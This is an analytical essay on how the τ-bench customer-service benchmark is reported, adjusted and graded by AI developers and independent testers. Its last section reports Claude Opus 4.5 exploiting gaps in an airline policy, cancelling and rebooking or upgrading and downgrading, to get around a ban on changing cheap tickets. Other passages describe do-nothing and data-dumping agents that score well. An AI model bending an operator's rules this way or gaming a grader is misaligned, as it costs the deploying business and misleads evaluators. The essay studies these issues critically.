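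### A test of tool use

The labels that launch posts give τ-bench are nearly all about tools. Anthropic gives a fuller description in its system cards, where it quotes Sierra's account of the test, which includes talking to simulated users and following policies "in a consistent manner". OpenAI explains that a user may communicate and take actions, but only in the small print of the GPT-5 post, so people who read just the heading and the number would miss it.

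"Tool use" is an accurate but incomplete description. The agent can't finish a τ-bench task without tools, and many of the failures Yao and colleagues found were wrong details in tool calls. But the label leaves out the human user and the business's own rules, the two things they had said earlier tests lacked. A company looking for an agent that checks before it acts would have no reason to look under "Function Calling".

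The label also determines which tests are grouped with τ²-bench and can later replace it. In the GPT-5.5 post, OpenAI groups it with BrowseComp, a web-search test, and with MCP Atlas and Toolathlon, which test whether an agent can find and operate the right software. If all four count as tests of tool use, a developer can drop τ²-bench, the only one with a simulated customer, and still report tool-use results.

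OpenAI's phrase "complex customer-service workflows" is a partial exception. It describes the kind of work the agent did but leaves out that the agent had someone to talk to.

### The part played by an outside index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, also published scores. It combines several tests into a single figure called the Intelligence Index. Its rankings are "closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers", according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

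Artificial Analysis added τ²-bench telecom to its evaluations on 2 September 2025, less than four weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5 post, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis ran the 114 tasks itself, three times on each model, so a model could get a τ²-bench score even if its developer had never run the test.

This mattered most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whose developers often have a smaller audience than OpenAI or Anthropic. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported 93% on telecom. In a passage that Willison quotes, it called τ²-bench "an agentic tool use benchmark", a label developers had already been using. The top three models on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* are JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2,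 both at 99.1%, and GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, at 98.8%.

The index also brought the test back into launch posts indirectly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 post cites the Intelligence Index, and a note lists the index's ten tests, including τ²-bench telecom. During these months, any index score that a developer quoted was partly based on τ²-bench.

In January 2026 Artificial Analysis removed from its index three tests that, as VentureBeat notes, AI companies had long cited in their marketing. It kept τ²-bench telecom until June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with τ³-bench's banking tasks as part of a move to harder and more realistic scenarios that "better separate frontier models". The banking tasks made up 14% of the index, the third-largest share. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a corrected version of them from Sierra.

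By September, Banking's weight in the index was down to 5%, and that same month Artificial Analysis replaced it with AutomationBench-AA, its own version of a test from the software company Zapier. τ-bench had been in the index for about a year. Artificial Analysis wanted less saturation, broader workflows that run across several business applications, and more tests with private tasks, which developers can't prepare their models for.

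The Artificial Analysis index, which gave every model a score, seems more likely to have spread developers' existing choices of tests than to have prompted those choices. Artificial Analysis added τ²-bench after OpenAI had featured it prominently, and it added AutomationBench after Anthropic had included that test in its cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. These are only two cases, though, and Artificial Analysis gives its own reasons for the changes.

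### Why developers may have stopped

Neither company explains the disappearance in these documents, so any account of the motive is an inference.

Saturation is an obvious reason to replace the telecom test. A table in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 compares five models on telecom, and their scores run from 98.0% to 99.3%, a difference of about one and a half tasks out of 114. A single pass through the tasks has a standard error of about 1.3 points at this level, so a buyer couldn't use the scores to choose between the models. In the same table, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, run from 51.0% to 65.4%. Anthropic does replace tests because of saturation. The same card says it developed new safety tests because older ones were nearing saturation.

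Retail scores ranged from 82.0% to 91.9%, leaving more room for improvement. Some of the remaining points may have been unattainable, because errors by the simulated customer can make a retail task impossible to complete.

Faults in the tasks are another possible reason the test was missing from Anthropic's June card, since Anthropic had cited loopholes when it left out the airline domain. But Sierra says several of the corrections in the March τ³-bench release came from Anthropic, so this objection was weaker in June than in February, when Anthropic's card still included the test.

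Saturation also can't explain why developers didn't move on to τ³-bench. Its banking tasks, which also come from Sierra, are far from saturated. They had been public for five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reported only telecom. Sierra later ran GPT-5.5 on the banking tasks and got 37.4%, the best result on its leaderboard at the time. It invited model providers to evaluate their own models on banking, but Anthropic's cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, published in the following months, have no section on it.

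Five weeks may have been too short for OpenAI, but it's harder to say that about Anthropic in July. A low score wouldn't necessarily have deterred Anthropic either, because it reported 26.0% for Opus 5 on AutomationBench, up from 17.0% for its predecessor. A large improvement on a hard test is good material for a release even when the score is low.

A better explanation seems to be that developers changed what they were selling. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.5 post that users can hand over a messy task with many parts, without managing every step, and trust the model to work through ambiguity "and keep going". Anthropic says the largest gains in Opus 5 were in programming, computer use and long knowledge-work tasks. A customer who answers questions and changes her mind has no obvious place in that kind of work, so a customer-service test is a less natural way to advertise it.

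Researchers were still interested in τ-bench in 2026. Sierra called it the "de facto standard" in March, and on 11 May Barres announced in *news* that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted three papers on the newer versions of the test. The voice version still separates products well. In a progress chart from Ray and colleagues, the best score rises from 30% for an OpenAI voice model in August 2025 to 67% for an xAI voice model in April 2026.

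### Tests without a customer

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists seven tests under "Real-world professional tasks". MCP Atlas had appeared beside τ²-bench in earlier cards, and Anthropic kept it when it dropped τ²-bench. Toolathlon and AutomationBench were added more recently. All three require an agent to complete many steps using other companies' software, but none of them seems to require it to talk to anyone.

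AutomationBench is the clearest example of a test with no customer, though it keeps company rules like those in τ-bench. The agent receives a single instruction and works in a simulated company with 47 applications, such as a customer database, a chat service and a set of spreadsheets. It has to find the right functions, obey several layers of business policy and avoid planted distractions. A program then checks the final state of the applications. Anthropic doesn't mention a user in its descriptions of MCP Atlas and Toolathlon either. Opus 5 took about 23 turns on average in a Toolathlon run, but these are the model's own turns with its tools.

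In AA-Briefcase, a test of business projects that simulate several weeks of work, Artificial Analysis tells the agent, "You cannot interact with the user during the task." If something is unclear, the agent should make an assumption and record it in a summary for the user at the end, whereas in τ-bench it could ask the user. The agent can give up if the task is impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing.

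The Legal Agent Benchmark, made by the legal software company Harvey, has a similar gap. Each task gives the model a minimal request, as if from a law firm partner to a junior colleague, and the model must work out the rest from a closed set of emails, templates and case files. It can't ask the partner what they meant, as a human junior could. In HealthBench, another test in the Opus 5 card, the model deals with patients, but Anthropic gave it no tools, and a second model grades its answers by criteria that experts wrote.

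The newer tests still check one form of deference, and they may check it better than τ²-bench telecom does. In AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis separates objectives, which the agent must achieve, from guardrails, conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent gets partial credit for completing some of the objectives, but breaking any guardrail reduces its score for the task to zero. A guardrail might require the agent to leave other customers' records alone, which is close to scope restraint. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 68.5% on this measure and completed every objective without breaking a guardrail on 41.6% of the tasks.

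These tests have no one to answer the model, so they can't measure confirmation or clarification. Anthropic acknowledged a similar limitation of its own finance test in its Opus 4.6 card. It noted that the scores reflect work the model produced in one go, whereas most analysts go back and forth with these tools.

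## How developers choose and adjust the version they report

Anthropic published two airline scores for Claude Opus 4.5, 70.1% on the tasks as Sierra released them and 87.8% after Anthropic corrected some of them. Neither score is wrong, but readers comparing one with another company's airline score need to know which it is. Below its table of results, Anthropic also discloses that it added text to the agent's instructions, added other text to the telecom customer's instructions, and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, play the customer.

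Some of these choices can move a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

### Extra instructions

A developer can add its own text to the policy that the agent reads. Anthropic added text aimed at mistakes Claude was known to make with the standard prompt. OpenAI also gave GPT‑5.2 a "brief, generally helpful instruction" in the telecom domain to boost its performance (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025).

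GPT-5.4's telecom scores suggest how much such an instruction can matter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports a score of 98.9%. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 some weeks later, it published telecom results for both models, saying it had not adjusted the prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored 92.8%. The drop is equal to about seven of the 114 tasks, and the failure rate rose more than sixfold. The missing instruction is the most likely cause.

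GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% with the original prompts and GPT-4.1 as the customer, 5.2 points higher than the older model under the same conditions. Someone who compared only the two launch posts would conclude that the new model was about one task worse.

OpenAI left the telecom row blank for other companies' models because those companies had adjusted their prompts. This was both careful and convenient. A successor has some room to improve on a score of 92.8%, but almost none on a score of 98.9%.

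Anthropic was less strict in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores it listed for GPT-5.2 exactly match those in OpenAI's launch post, so it probably copied them. If so, the telecom score is from a run that used OpenAI's extra instruction.

It's hard to say whether an added instruction is unfair. A real airline would surely tune its prompt too, adding a line if its agent kept forgetting the second half of a request. But a model's developer can read transcripts of the model's failures on a public test and write an instruction for exactly those failures. A customer who buys the model doesn't get that instruction and faces different failures.

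Rewriting the agent's policy can raise a small model's score substantially. *Tau² Benchmark* (Hejman, 2025) describes a rewrite that raised GPT-5 mini's success rate by more than 20% on the same tasks.

Text added to an agent's prompt can also invalidate its results. In December 2025, a team at Princeton University removed all of one agent's results from its leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because some of the worked examples in the agent's prompt had come from the test itself.

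### The model that plays the customer

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 to play the customer when it tested Opus 4.5, and OpenAI used GPT-4.1 when it tested GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1 is the usual choice on Sierra's official leaderboard, according to EvalScope's *tau2-bench*, a guide to running the test with another company's software.

A simulated customer who volunteers details makes the agent's job easier, and a stubborn one makes it harder. Future AGI's *tau-bench explained* therefore calls a score "a statement about a pairing, not about an agent alone". Future AGI sells testing tools, but the point is sound. Anthropic doesn't report Opus 4.5's score with GPT-4.1 as the customer, so readers can't tell from its table how much changing the customer model affected the result.

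The choice probably matters less in telecom than in retail and airline. Barres and colleagues tied the telecom customer's actions to the simulated phone, whereas the customer in retail and airline has only its hidden instructions to follow.

Anthropic added text for both the simulated telecom customer and the agent, and the same score reflects both changes. The customer text is easier to defend because it corrects a fault in the test. Some simulated customers ended the conversation wrongly, which left the agent unable to fix their phones. The agent text changes what the test measures, because the model now gets a reminder of the mistakes it tends to make as well as the policy it has to follow.

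### Runs, effort and software

Anthropic averaged five runs for each score. OpenAI doesn't say in the GPT-5 post how many runs it made, but it must have made more than one, because a single run through 50 airline tasks can't produce a score of 62.6%.

Averaging several runs makes a score steadier, but only pass^k shows whether the agent is consistent. Sierra's *tau-bench*, the code page for the original test, has both kinds of figure for some early models in retail:

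| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 69.2% | 57.6% | 50.9% | 46.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 62.6% | 50.6% | 43.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 49.1% | 43.0% | 38.3% |

Anthropic reported the single-attempt score, 69.2%, in its October 2024 launch announcement. It could as truthfully have reported 46.2%, the score for succeeding four times in a row. The choice can also affect comparisons between models. The older Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 2.2 points on single attempts but by only 0.4 points on four in a row.

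Developers also decide how long a model may think before it answers. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its Opus 4.5 summary table with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length first. It ran the retail and telecom tests for Opus 4.5 without extended thinking, and doesn't give the scores with it. For two programming tests in the same card, Anthropic gives results at two settings and uses the higher result for each in the summary table. The differences were small, 0.3 and 1.5 points.

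The software around the model can matter far more. On Princeton's leaderboard, GPT-5 at medium effort has two airline entries, at 48% and 30%, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini at high effort has two, at 56% and 18%. Each entry is a single run of 50 tasks, so some of the difference is luck, but luck doesn't explain o4-mini's 38-point gap. The most plausible reason is a difference in scaffolds, the programs that pass messages and tool calls back and forth, which the leaderboard lists for each agent.

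Here is what the two companies disclosed about four of their scores:

| Model | Domains reported | Text added for the agent | Who played the customer | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Airline, retail, telecom | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Airline (two versions), retail, telecom | Yes, aimed at known mistakes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Retail, telecom | Yes, in telecom | Not stated | Not stated |
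| GPT-5.5 | Telecom | None | GPT-4.1 | Not stated |

No two rows in the table match. Anthropic disclosed the most and published more detail about its prompts in a public code repository, which is partly why its choices are easy to question. A score reported without notes may involve just as many adjustments.

### Corrected tasks

Anthropic's corrections to the airline domain dealt with errors in how the tasks were set up and graded, among them the loopholes in the airline's policy. They raised the scores of all three Claude models in the table, but by very different amounts:

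| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are tied and Opus 4.1 is seven points behind. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 leads by ten points and the other two are tied. The corrections therefore changed how the models compare, as well as raising every score. Either the faults had hidden a real difference between the models, or the corrections created one.

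A developer usually finds faulty tasks by reading its own model's failures. It will find the faults that lowered its new model's score, but is less likely to notice faults that let the model pass when it should have failed, or that hurt only a competitor. This can happen without bad faith. Yao and colleagues had a milder form of the problem in 2024, when they tuned the τ-bench tasks by watching a single model attempt them.

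Most of the corrections were probably right, though. Anthropic submitted them to Sierra, which accepted several. The Princeton team's *Benchmark* page on the original airline tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50. Anthropic also advised against using the airline domain to compare models or to measure how well a model keeps to a policy, even though this undermined its own score.

Sierra released its own corrections, more than 75 by its count, with τ³-bench in March 2026. It removed incorrect expected actions and constraints that no agent could satisfy, clarified ambiguous instructions, and added instructions for simulated customers in situations that hadn't been covered. Sierra credits much of this work to outsiders, above all to an audit at Amazon called τ²-Bench Verified.

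The corrections made the test fairer but old scores less useful, because an airline or retail score from 2025 comes from a slightly different test than one from the summer of 2026, even if both are called τ²-bench. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 five weeks after the corrections, it specified the prompts and the simulated customer but not which version of the tasks it had used. EvalScope handles this better because its installation command specifies an exact version of Sierra's code, so two people who follow the guide will at least run the same tasks.

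Airline scores from different reports may not be comparable. In October 2026 the best score in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* was 79.9%, by Claude Fable 5. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models and tests them all with the same tasks, policy, customer and grading. Fable 5 is a much newer and stronger model than Opus 4.5, yet it scored about eight points below the 87.8% that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.5 eleven months earlier. This gap doesn't show that Anthropic's models got worse at airline work.

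### Why telecom

OpenAI's launch posts have focused mostly on the telecom domain. GPT-5 beat o3 by 38 points in telecom but scored slightly below it in airline, and only the telecom result appeared near the top of the post. Readers will naturally suspect that OpenAI picked the domain that made its model look good.

In September 2025, Hejman's post reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One commenter, tedsanders, who said they worked at OpenAI, quoted a remark that GPT-5 had improved much in only one domain and that OpenAI had somehow overlooked the others. They replied that they could take part of the blame for the emphasis on telecom. They conceded that "we no doubt highlight the evals that make us look good", but denied that this was "unprincipled cherry picking".

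The defence was about grading. In retail and airline, the task writers have one correct solution in mind, and an agent that finds another valid one gets 0. Telecom accepts any route to a working phone. It also has better simulated customers. For these reasons, tedsanders argued, scores in the older domains had stopped climbing at around 60% for airline and 80% for retail, and even a superintelligence would probably get stuck there. (They offered to bet $100 on it.)

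Evidence supports much of this. Barres and colleagues found half as many serious customer errors in telecom as in the other two domains. Anthropic's corrections show that a good airline agent was losing many points because of faulty tasks. OpenAI gave the same reason for dropping airline from its GPT-5.2 post, citing the lower quality of the grading. Artificial Analysis, which has no model of its own to promote, also chose telecom for its index.

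The description of the grading is a little too harsh. In the retail and airline domains, a valid alternative fails only if it leaves different records. Telecom grading is more lenient partly because its narrower check can miss a change the agent shouldn't have made.

The $100 also looks at risk. Two months later, Opus 4.5 scored 88.9% in retail and 70.1% on the original airline tasks, and Opus 4.6 later reached 91.9% in retail. The scores had not been stuck at a ceiling, but this isn't a clean refutation because Anthropic had added its extra instructions and used its own simulated customer, at least for Opus 4.5.

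OpenAI's later handling of retail fits the suspicion better than the defence. GPT-5 had scored 81.1% there, GPT-5.1 77.9% and GPT-5.2 82.0%. Inspect Evals reports a standard error of 3.6 points for its own GPT-5 retail score, so these differences are small and OpenAI had no clear progress to show. Anthropic was meanwhile about seven points ahead. OpenAI left retail out of its tables for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 but kept telecom, which was saturated and therefore an odd choice if clean measurement was the only consideration.

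However, OpenAI published GPT-5's results for all three domains, including the one where it scored lower than the older model. OpenAI could have omitted that result if it had wanted to hide it.

Both explanations are probably true. Telecom is a sound test of tool use, and OpenAI also had good reason to favor it. The telecom result is strong evidence that GPT-5 was much better than o3 at long sequences of tool calls. It doesn't measure how well GPT-5 applies fare rules or turns down requests, and a buyer who needed a model for that work would have needed the row of the table where OpenAI reported no gain.

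### Sierra's leaderboard

Sierra has set rules for its public leaderboard to try to make scores comparable. The *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* says that developers often publish results with little detail and rarely share their prompts, set-ups and computing budgets. Entries link to the data behind them, and Sierra marks an entry as verified if the submission includes complete recordings of the conversations, which let anyone step through what the agent and the customer did.

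The instructions in *tau2-bench*, a copy of Sierra's code page, require a valid entry to cover retail, airline and telecom, and to use the same agent model and the same customer model, each with the same settings, in every domain. Under these rules, OpenAI couldn't have submitted only its telecom result for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic couldn't have left out airline, as it did when it launched Opus 4.6.

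The rules do less to make different companies' entries comparable. Each submission must use the same simulated customer throughout, but different submissions can use different ones. Verification confirms that a result is genuine, but it doesn't establish that two results were produced under the same conditions, since a genuine entry can still have used a prompt that helped the model.

Developers don't have to submit results to Sierra's leaderboard. They can publish scores in a launch post, which reaches more readers and whose contents Sierra doesn't control. Scores that developers publish themselves then appear in other people's rankings. Steel.dev, for example, ranks τ-bench results from several sources, and its top score, 88.2% for Step-3.5-Flash, comes from a technical report by the model's developer, StepFun. Steel.dev ranks these results together, though it warns that prompts, tool descriptions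 and numbers of trials differ between submissions.

### Banking scores

Telecom scores are now near the maximum, so progress is easier to see in the banking domain. The best first-attempt score there rose from 25.5% at launch (GPT-5.2) to 37.4% (GPT-5.5).

Sierra also says that the share of tasks solved in all four attempts "more than doubled", from 9.3% to 20.6%. But the 9.3% was GPT-5.2's result, and the best agent at launch scored 13.4%. Measured from that score, the share rose by about half, which is still a substantial gain in a few months.

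The test conditions also changed. GPT-5.2 had run at high reasoning effort. For the later runs, Sierra set every model to its maximum effort and let it choose how to search the bank's documents, using keyword search, search by meaning, and a command line for browsing the files. Some of the 11.9 points may therefore come from more thinking time and better search tools. GPT-5.5 does seem to search better, averaging 9.1 searches per task compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2.

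Newer models have scored higher. In Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking*, the top scores are 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. The gap between first and third is less than one task out of 97, so the order means very little.

The step from 37.4% to 51.3% is harder to interpret because the two figures come from different testers, and Artificial Analysis had moved to a corrected version of the banking tasks in August. Corrections alone raised Opus 4.5's score by more than 17 points in Anthropic's airline table.

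## Which kinds of deference the score rewards

A developer can change the prompt, the simulated customer and even the tasks, but the reward in the retail and airline domains always works the same way. The agent gets 1 if the final database is correct and its messages contain any required information, and 0 otherwise. Asking a question, handing over a case or holding back can therefore raise the score only by affecting the final database or the required information, and usually only through the database.

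In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) split recorded runs into steps that change the environment, called write actions, and steps that don't, and estimated how deviations affect an agent's odds of success. Each additional deviation in a write action cut the odds by up to 92% in airline tasks and up to 96% in retail tasks. For an agent with a 60% chance of solving a task, or odds of 3 to 2, a 92% cut in the odds would lower that chance to about 11%. A result like this was almost guaranteed, because one wrong entry in the final database gives the agent a score of 0.

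### Confirmation

The policy requires the agent to get the customer's approval before it changes a booking or an order. But Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can still score 1 after acting "without explicit user confirmation".

Suppose the agent has settled on a write action, nothing else in the task is in doubt, and q is the probability that the action is correct. If the agent acts at once, its expected reward is q. If it asks first and the action is wrong, the customer may object and put it right. Call the chance of that d. If the action is right, the question may still upset things, for instance because the model playing the customer wavers or ends the conversation early. Call that chance f. The expected reward after asking is

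q(1 − f) + (1 − q)d

so asking adds

(1 − q)d − qf

An agent's question affects this sum only if the customer's answer changes what the agent writes to the database, so a question adds nothing if the customer just says yes.

If d were 0.5 and f were 0.01 (invented numbers), an agent that is right 60% of the time would gain about 19 points by asking, and one that is right 95% of the time would gain about 1.5. So the score rewards an agent less for checking with customers as it gets better at working out what they want, even though a customer's right to approve a charge on her card doesn't shrink.

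In practice d may be quite low. The shopper who wanted a dimmer lamp accepted the wrong one without checking, so asking her to confirm wouldn't have saved the task. Yao and colleagues' task design also limits what a confirmation can reveal. The hidden instructions have to lead to a single correct database, so a simulated customer has her preferences from the start, whereas a real customer may decide only when she hears the total.

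The customer's reply can still change what the agent does. Mia Li, the passenger in Yao and colleagues' illustration, wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on a basic economy ticket that she booked 21 hours earlier. The agent explains that it can't change the ticket but can cancel it and book a new one because the booking is less than 24 hours old, and asks whether she wants that. According to her hidden instructions, she does if a change isn't possible. But she tells the agent to just cancel the ticket, and it does.

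The answer key, which the illustration doesn't include, determines whether the question helps the score. If the key contains only the cancellation, asking is worth the whole point. If it also contains a new booking, as her instructions suggest, the agent loses the point by doing what the customer told it, which is the risk f stands for.

Apart from that risk, asking has little effect on the score. The agent can take up to 30 actions, and using more of them doesn't lower the reward. An agent that follows the policy and always asks should therefore do about as well as an equally capable agent that never asks. Developers don't have to train the habit out of a model to get a good score, but a buyer can't infer from a score of 90% that the agent asked any questions.

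### Clarification

The same calculation applies to clarifying questions, but q is much lower. A customer with two trips booked asks the agent to cancel "my trip". An agent that picks one at random has a q of 0.5. If it asks, the customer almost always names the right one, so d is close to 1 and asking adds nearly 50 points. When the missing fact is a user ID, q is practically zero, and the agent can't do the task without asking.

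The score therefore rewards clarification much more than confirmation, although the two can sound alike to a customer. Clarification matters even more under the retail rules, because the agent can exchange items from an order only once. The GPT-4o agent that exchanged one of "a couple of items" failed the whole task because it didn't ask a clarifying question.

pass^k strengthens the incentive. An agent that flips a coin between two trips solves the task in half of its attempts, which is a respectable contribution to an average. Its chance of solving it four times in a row is one in sixteen. An agent that asks would succeed nearly every time on both measures. (An agent that always guesses the same trip is either always right or always wrong, so pass^k doesn't catch it on a single task.) The developers' launch documents give plain success rates, which are kinder to guessing.

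Some things weaken the link between the score and asking good questions. The agent can look up many facts without asking, and the reward is the same if it asks the customer for an order number that was already on the screen, which would annoy a real customer. Simulated customers also tend to volunteer information early, as Jain and Sandhu found, and each fact they volunteer raises q without any effort by the agent. So an agent with a high score must be able to get the facts it needs from a customer, but it may never have had to notice that one was missing.

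### Handover and the agent that does nothing

In the airline domain, six of the agent's 13 tools write to the database. The tool that transfers a customer to a human isn't one of them. Yao and colleagues' answer key for each task lists only the correct write actions and any information the agent must give, so the scoring program doesn't check whether the agent correctly transferred the customer.

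Consider a passenger who asks for a refund on a ticket that the airline doesn't refund. The right response is to look up the booking, explain the rule and decline. If the task requires no particular information, the original scoring rule gives these results:

| What the agent does | Does it follow the policy? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking, explains the rule and declines | Yes | 1 |
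| Transfers the passenger to a human without looking | No | 1 |
| Declines rudely and gives a false reason | No | 1 |
| Says that it has cancelled the ticket, but hasn't | No | 1 |
| Never replies | No | 1 |
| Cancels the ticket and refunds the fare | No | 0 |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried the fifth of these on the whole test, using an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), compared with about 35% of the airline tasks for the GPT-4o agent.

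The do-nothing agent passed these tasks because they contain a request that the agent should turn down. The correct final database is the same as the starting one, and the answer key requires no text. Zhu and colleagues point out that their agent couldn't look up a booking or interpret a fare rule. It also gets the same result on every trial, so its pass^k is 38% for any k, while a real agent's pass^k normally falls as k rises.

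Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, which is the worst case. A competent agent would also pass the 19 tasks, by refusing for the right reasons, and its score would not be inflated. Nobody can tell from the score alone why an agent passed.

If GPT-4o had left the database alone in all 19 tasks, it would have scored at least 38% even without solving any of the others. It scored less, so it must have made changes that the answer key ruled out in some of those tasks, since that is essentially the only way to fail a task with no required text. Some of the keys were wrong, so a few of these changes may have been defensible. But a lower score on these tasks is direct evidence that an agent did something it shouldn't have, which is rare in a benchmark of this kind.

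An agent that transfers every customer at the first message would pass the same 19 airline tasks as the silent agent. It would break the policy in most of them, because the policy allows a transfer only when the agent can't handle the request itself. It would fail the tasks that need a booking or a refund, so the score discourages an agent from handing over work it should have done. But the score doesn't reward an agent for recognising a case that belongs with a human, because ignoring the customer earns just as much.

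Sierra has corrected many tasks since Zhu and colleagues ran their experiment. The code page for the 2024 test now opens with a warning that its tasks "are not updated", as Future AGI notes, and directs readers to the successor for the fixed ones. But correcting tasks doesn't remove this weakness, because an agent that never replies will still match the right ending whenever that ending is an unchanged database.

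To catch the silent agent, the program also has to check the steps the agent took, such as whether it looked up the booking or told the customer no. τ²-bench has criteria that could do this, including a check for required tool calls that would distinguish an agent that transfers the customer from one that stays silent. But Sierra's retail and airline scores still depend on the database and the required information. Inspect Evals' version of airline includes goals written in ordinary language, and a silent agent would presumably fail some of them.

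On the web page for *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend that test builders measure the process as well as the outcome. For confirmation, a program or a second model could check for a yes in the customer's last message before each write action. For handover, it could check that the agent transferred the customer in the cases that call for it and in no others. Neither check would be difficult to add, since the conversations are already saved.

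### Scope restraint

The score rewards scope restraint more directly than the other three forms of deference. If a customer asks for one more checked bag and the agent also moves her to business class, the final database contains a change that the answer key doesn't, and the reward is 0 even if she would have liked the upgrade.

This works because the program compares the whole database. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks, three of which compare the final state of an environment with a correct one. Of those three, only τ-bench passed their test for checking the irrelevant parts of the state as well as the relevant ones. They found that an agent could do extra damage in OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, without the grader detecting it. The telecom check has a similar limitation because it tests only whether the phone works.

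Even in the retail and airline domains, the comparison covers only the final state of the database. An agent that changes the wrong customer's address and then changes it back would pass. So would an agent that reads records it has no reason to open, because reading doesn't change the database.

Zhu and colleagues worked out that an agent that sends the customer all the data would pass 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. This is slightly more than the agent that does nothing, because in a few tasks the required text is somewhere in the data. The score therefore rewards disclosing the company's records to a caller, which would break almost any privacy rule.

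The agent also has to show restraint when a customer wants more than the company allows. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration of a product that enforces policies on agents, describes five airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes against the rules. One passenger wants to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a friend's birthday. Another says he booked this morning, but the record shows he booked 13 days ago. A third lies about having insurance. The agent has to trust the record over the customer and refrain from a write action that the software would allow.

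These are good tests of whether an agent respects the company's decisions, provided that the answer key is right, but some of the original airline tasks had wrong keys. The Princeton team's cleaned-up version of the test keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. According to its *Benchmark* page, some of the rejected keys contradicted the policy by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, or to issue compensation certificates when the conditions weren't met. On those tasks, an agent scored 0 for following the airline's rules and 1 for breaking them exactly as the key required.

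### Two ways to change an unchangeable ticket

Claude Opus 4.5 lost points on airline tasks where the grading required the agent to refuse any change to a basic economy reservation. Anthropic reports that the model instead looked for and found two sequences of permitted steps that would get the customer the same result.

The first was to cancel the reservation and make a new one for the dates the customer wanted. The model reasoned that this wasn't a "modification" under the policy's terms.

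The second was longer and used the gap in the rules on cabin upgrades. The model upgraded the passenger, changed the flight and, in some versions, downgraded the passenger again. In one transcript it wrote out the first two steps and concluded, "This would be within policy!"

Anthropic thinks empathy led the model to do this. When a simulated customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". Nobody had told it to look for ways round the rules, and the behaviour appeared in several versions of the model during development.

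Anthropic described the upgrade route differently in its two release documents. In the launch post, it presented the route as an insightful and legitimate solution that the test did not allow for, and as an example of the creative problem-solving that early users had praised. It added that in other settings, finding a clever way around an intended limit could count as gaming the rules. In the system card, Anthropic instead emphasized that the model was exploiting loopholes, even where this conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy, and described a gap between following the letter of instructions and following their spirit.

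The system card also advises businesses to write policies precisely enough to close such gaps, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it. An airline considering the model for its service desk needs this advice most, but is more likely to have read the launch post than the system card.

The model's behaviour has much to recommend it as customer service. The written policy allowed every step, and a written policy is the main way a company tells its staff what it wants. A passenger who upgrades pays the difference in fare and gets a ticket that can be changed, which is one of the things the airline sells. A good human clerk might well suggest the upgrade, particularly to someone who has just lost a relative.

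There is even stronger support for treating cancelling and rebooking as legitimate. The agent offers it to Mia Li in a conversation that Yao and colleagues present as an example of what a good agent should do. The difference is that Mia's ticket was less than a day old, so the policy plainly allowed her to cancel. If the passengers that Opus 4.5 helped also met the conditions for cancelling, it is hard to see why the same offer should count as a loophole in their case.

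Reward hacking usually means that a model gets a high score by a route that the test's builders didn't intend. Opus 4.5 instead got a lower score for what was, at most, exploiting the airline's rules on a customer's behalf.

The airline could still fairly complain. A ban on changing cheap tickets is pointless if anyone can get round it in two steps, and a model that can plan those steps can surely infer that. The version in which the passenger moves back down to basic economy is particularly hard to defend, because she ends up with a basic economy ticket on a different flight, which the airline said she couldn't have. If the airline also refunds the difference in fare, she has paid little or nothing for the change.

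It also matters who decides on exceptions. Many companies bend their rules for bereaved customers, but this airline hadn't told its agent to, and the airline bears the cost. A human clerk who bends a rule out of sympathy costs the company one fare, while a model that has found a gap in the rules can use it for every passenger with a sad enough story, whether or not the story is true.

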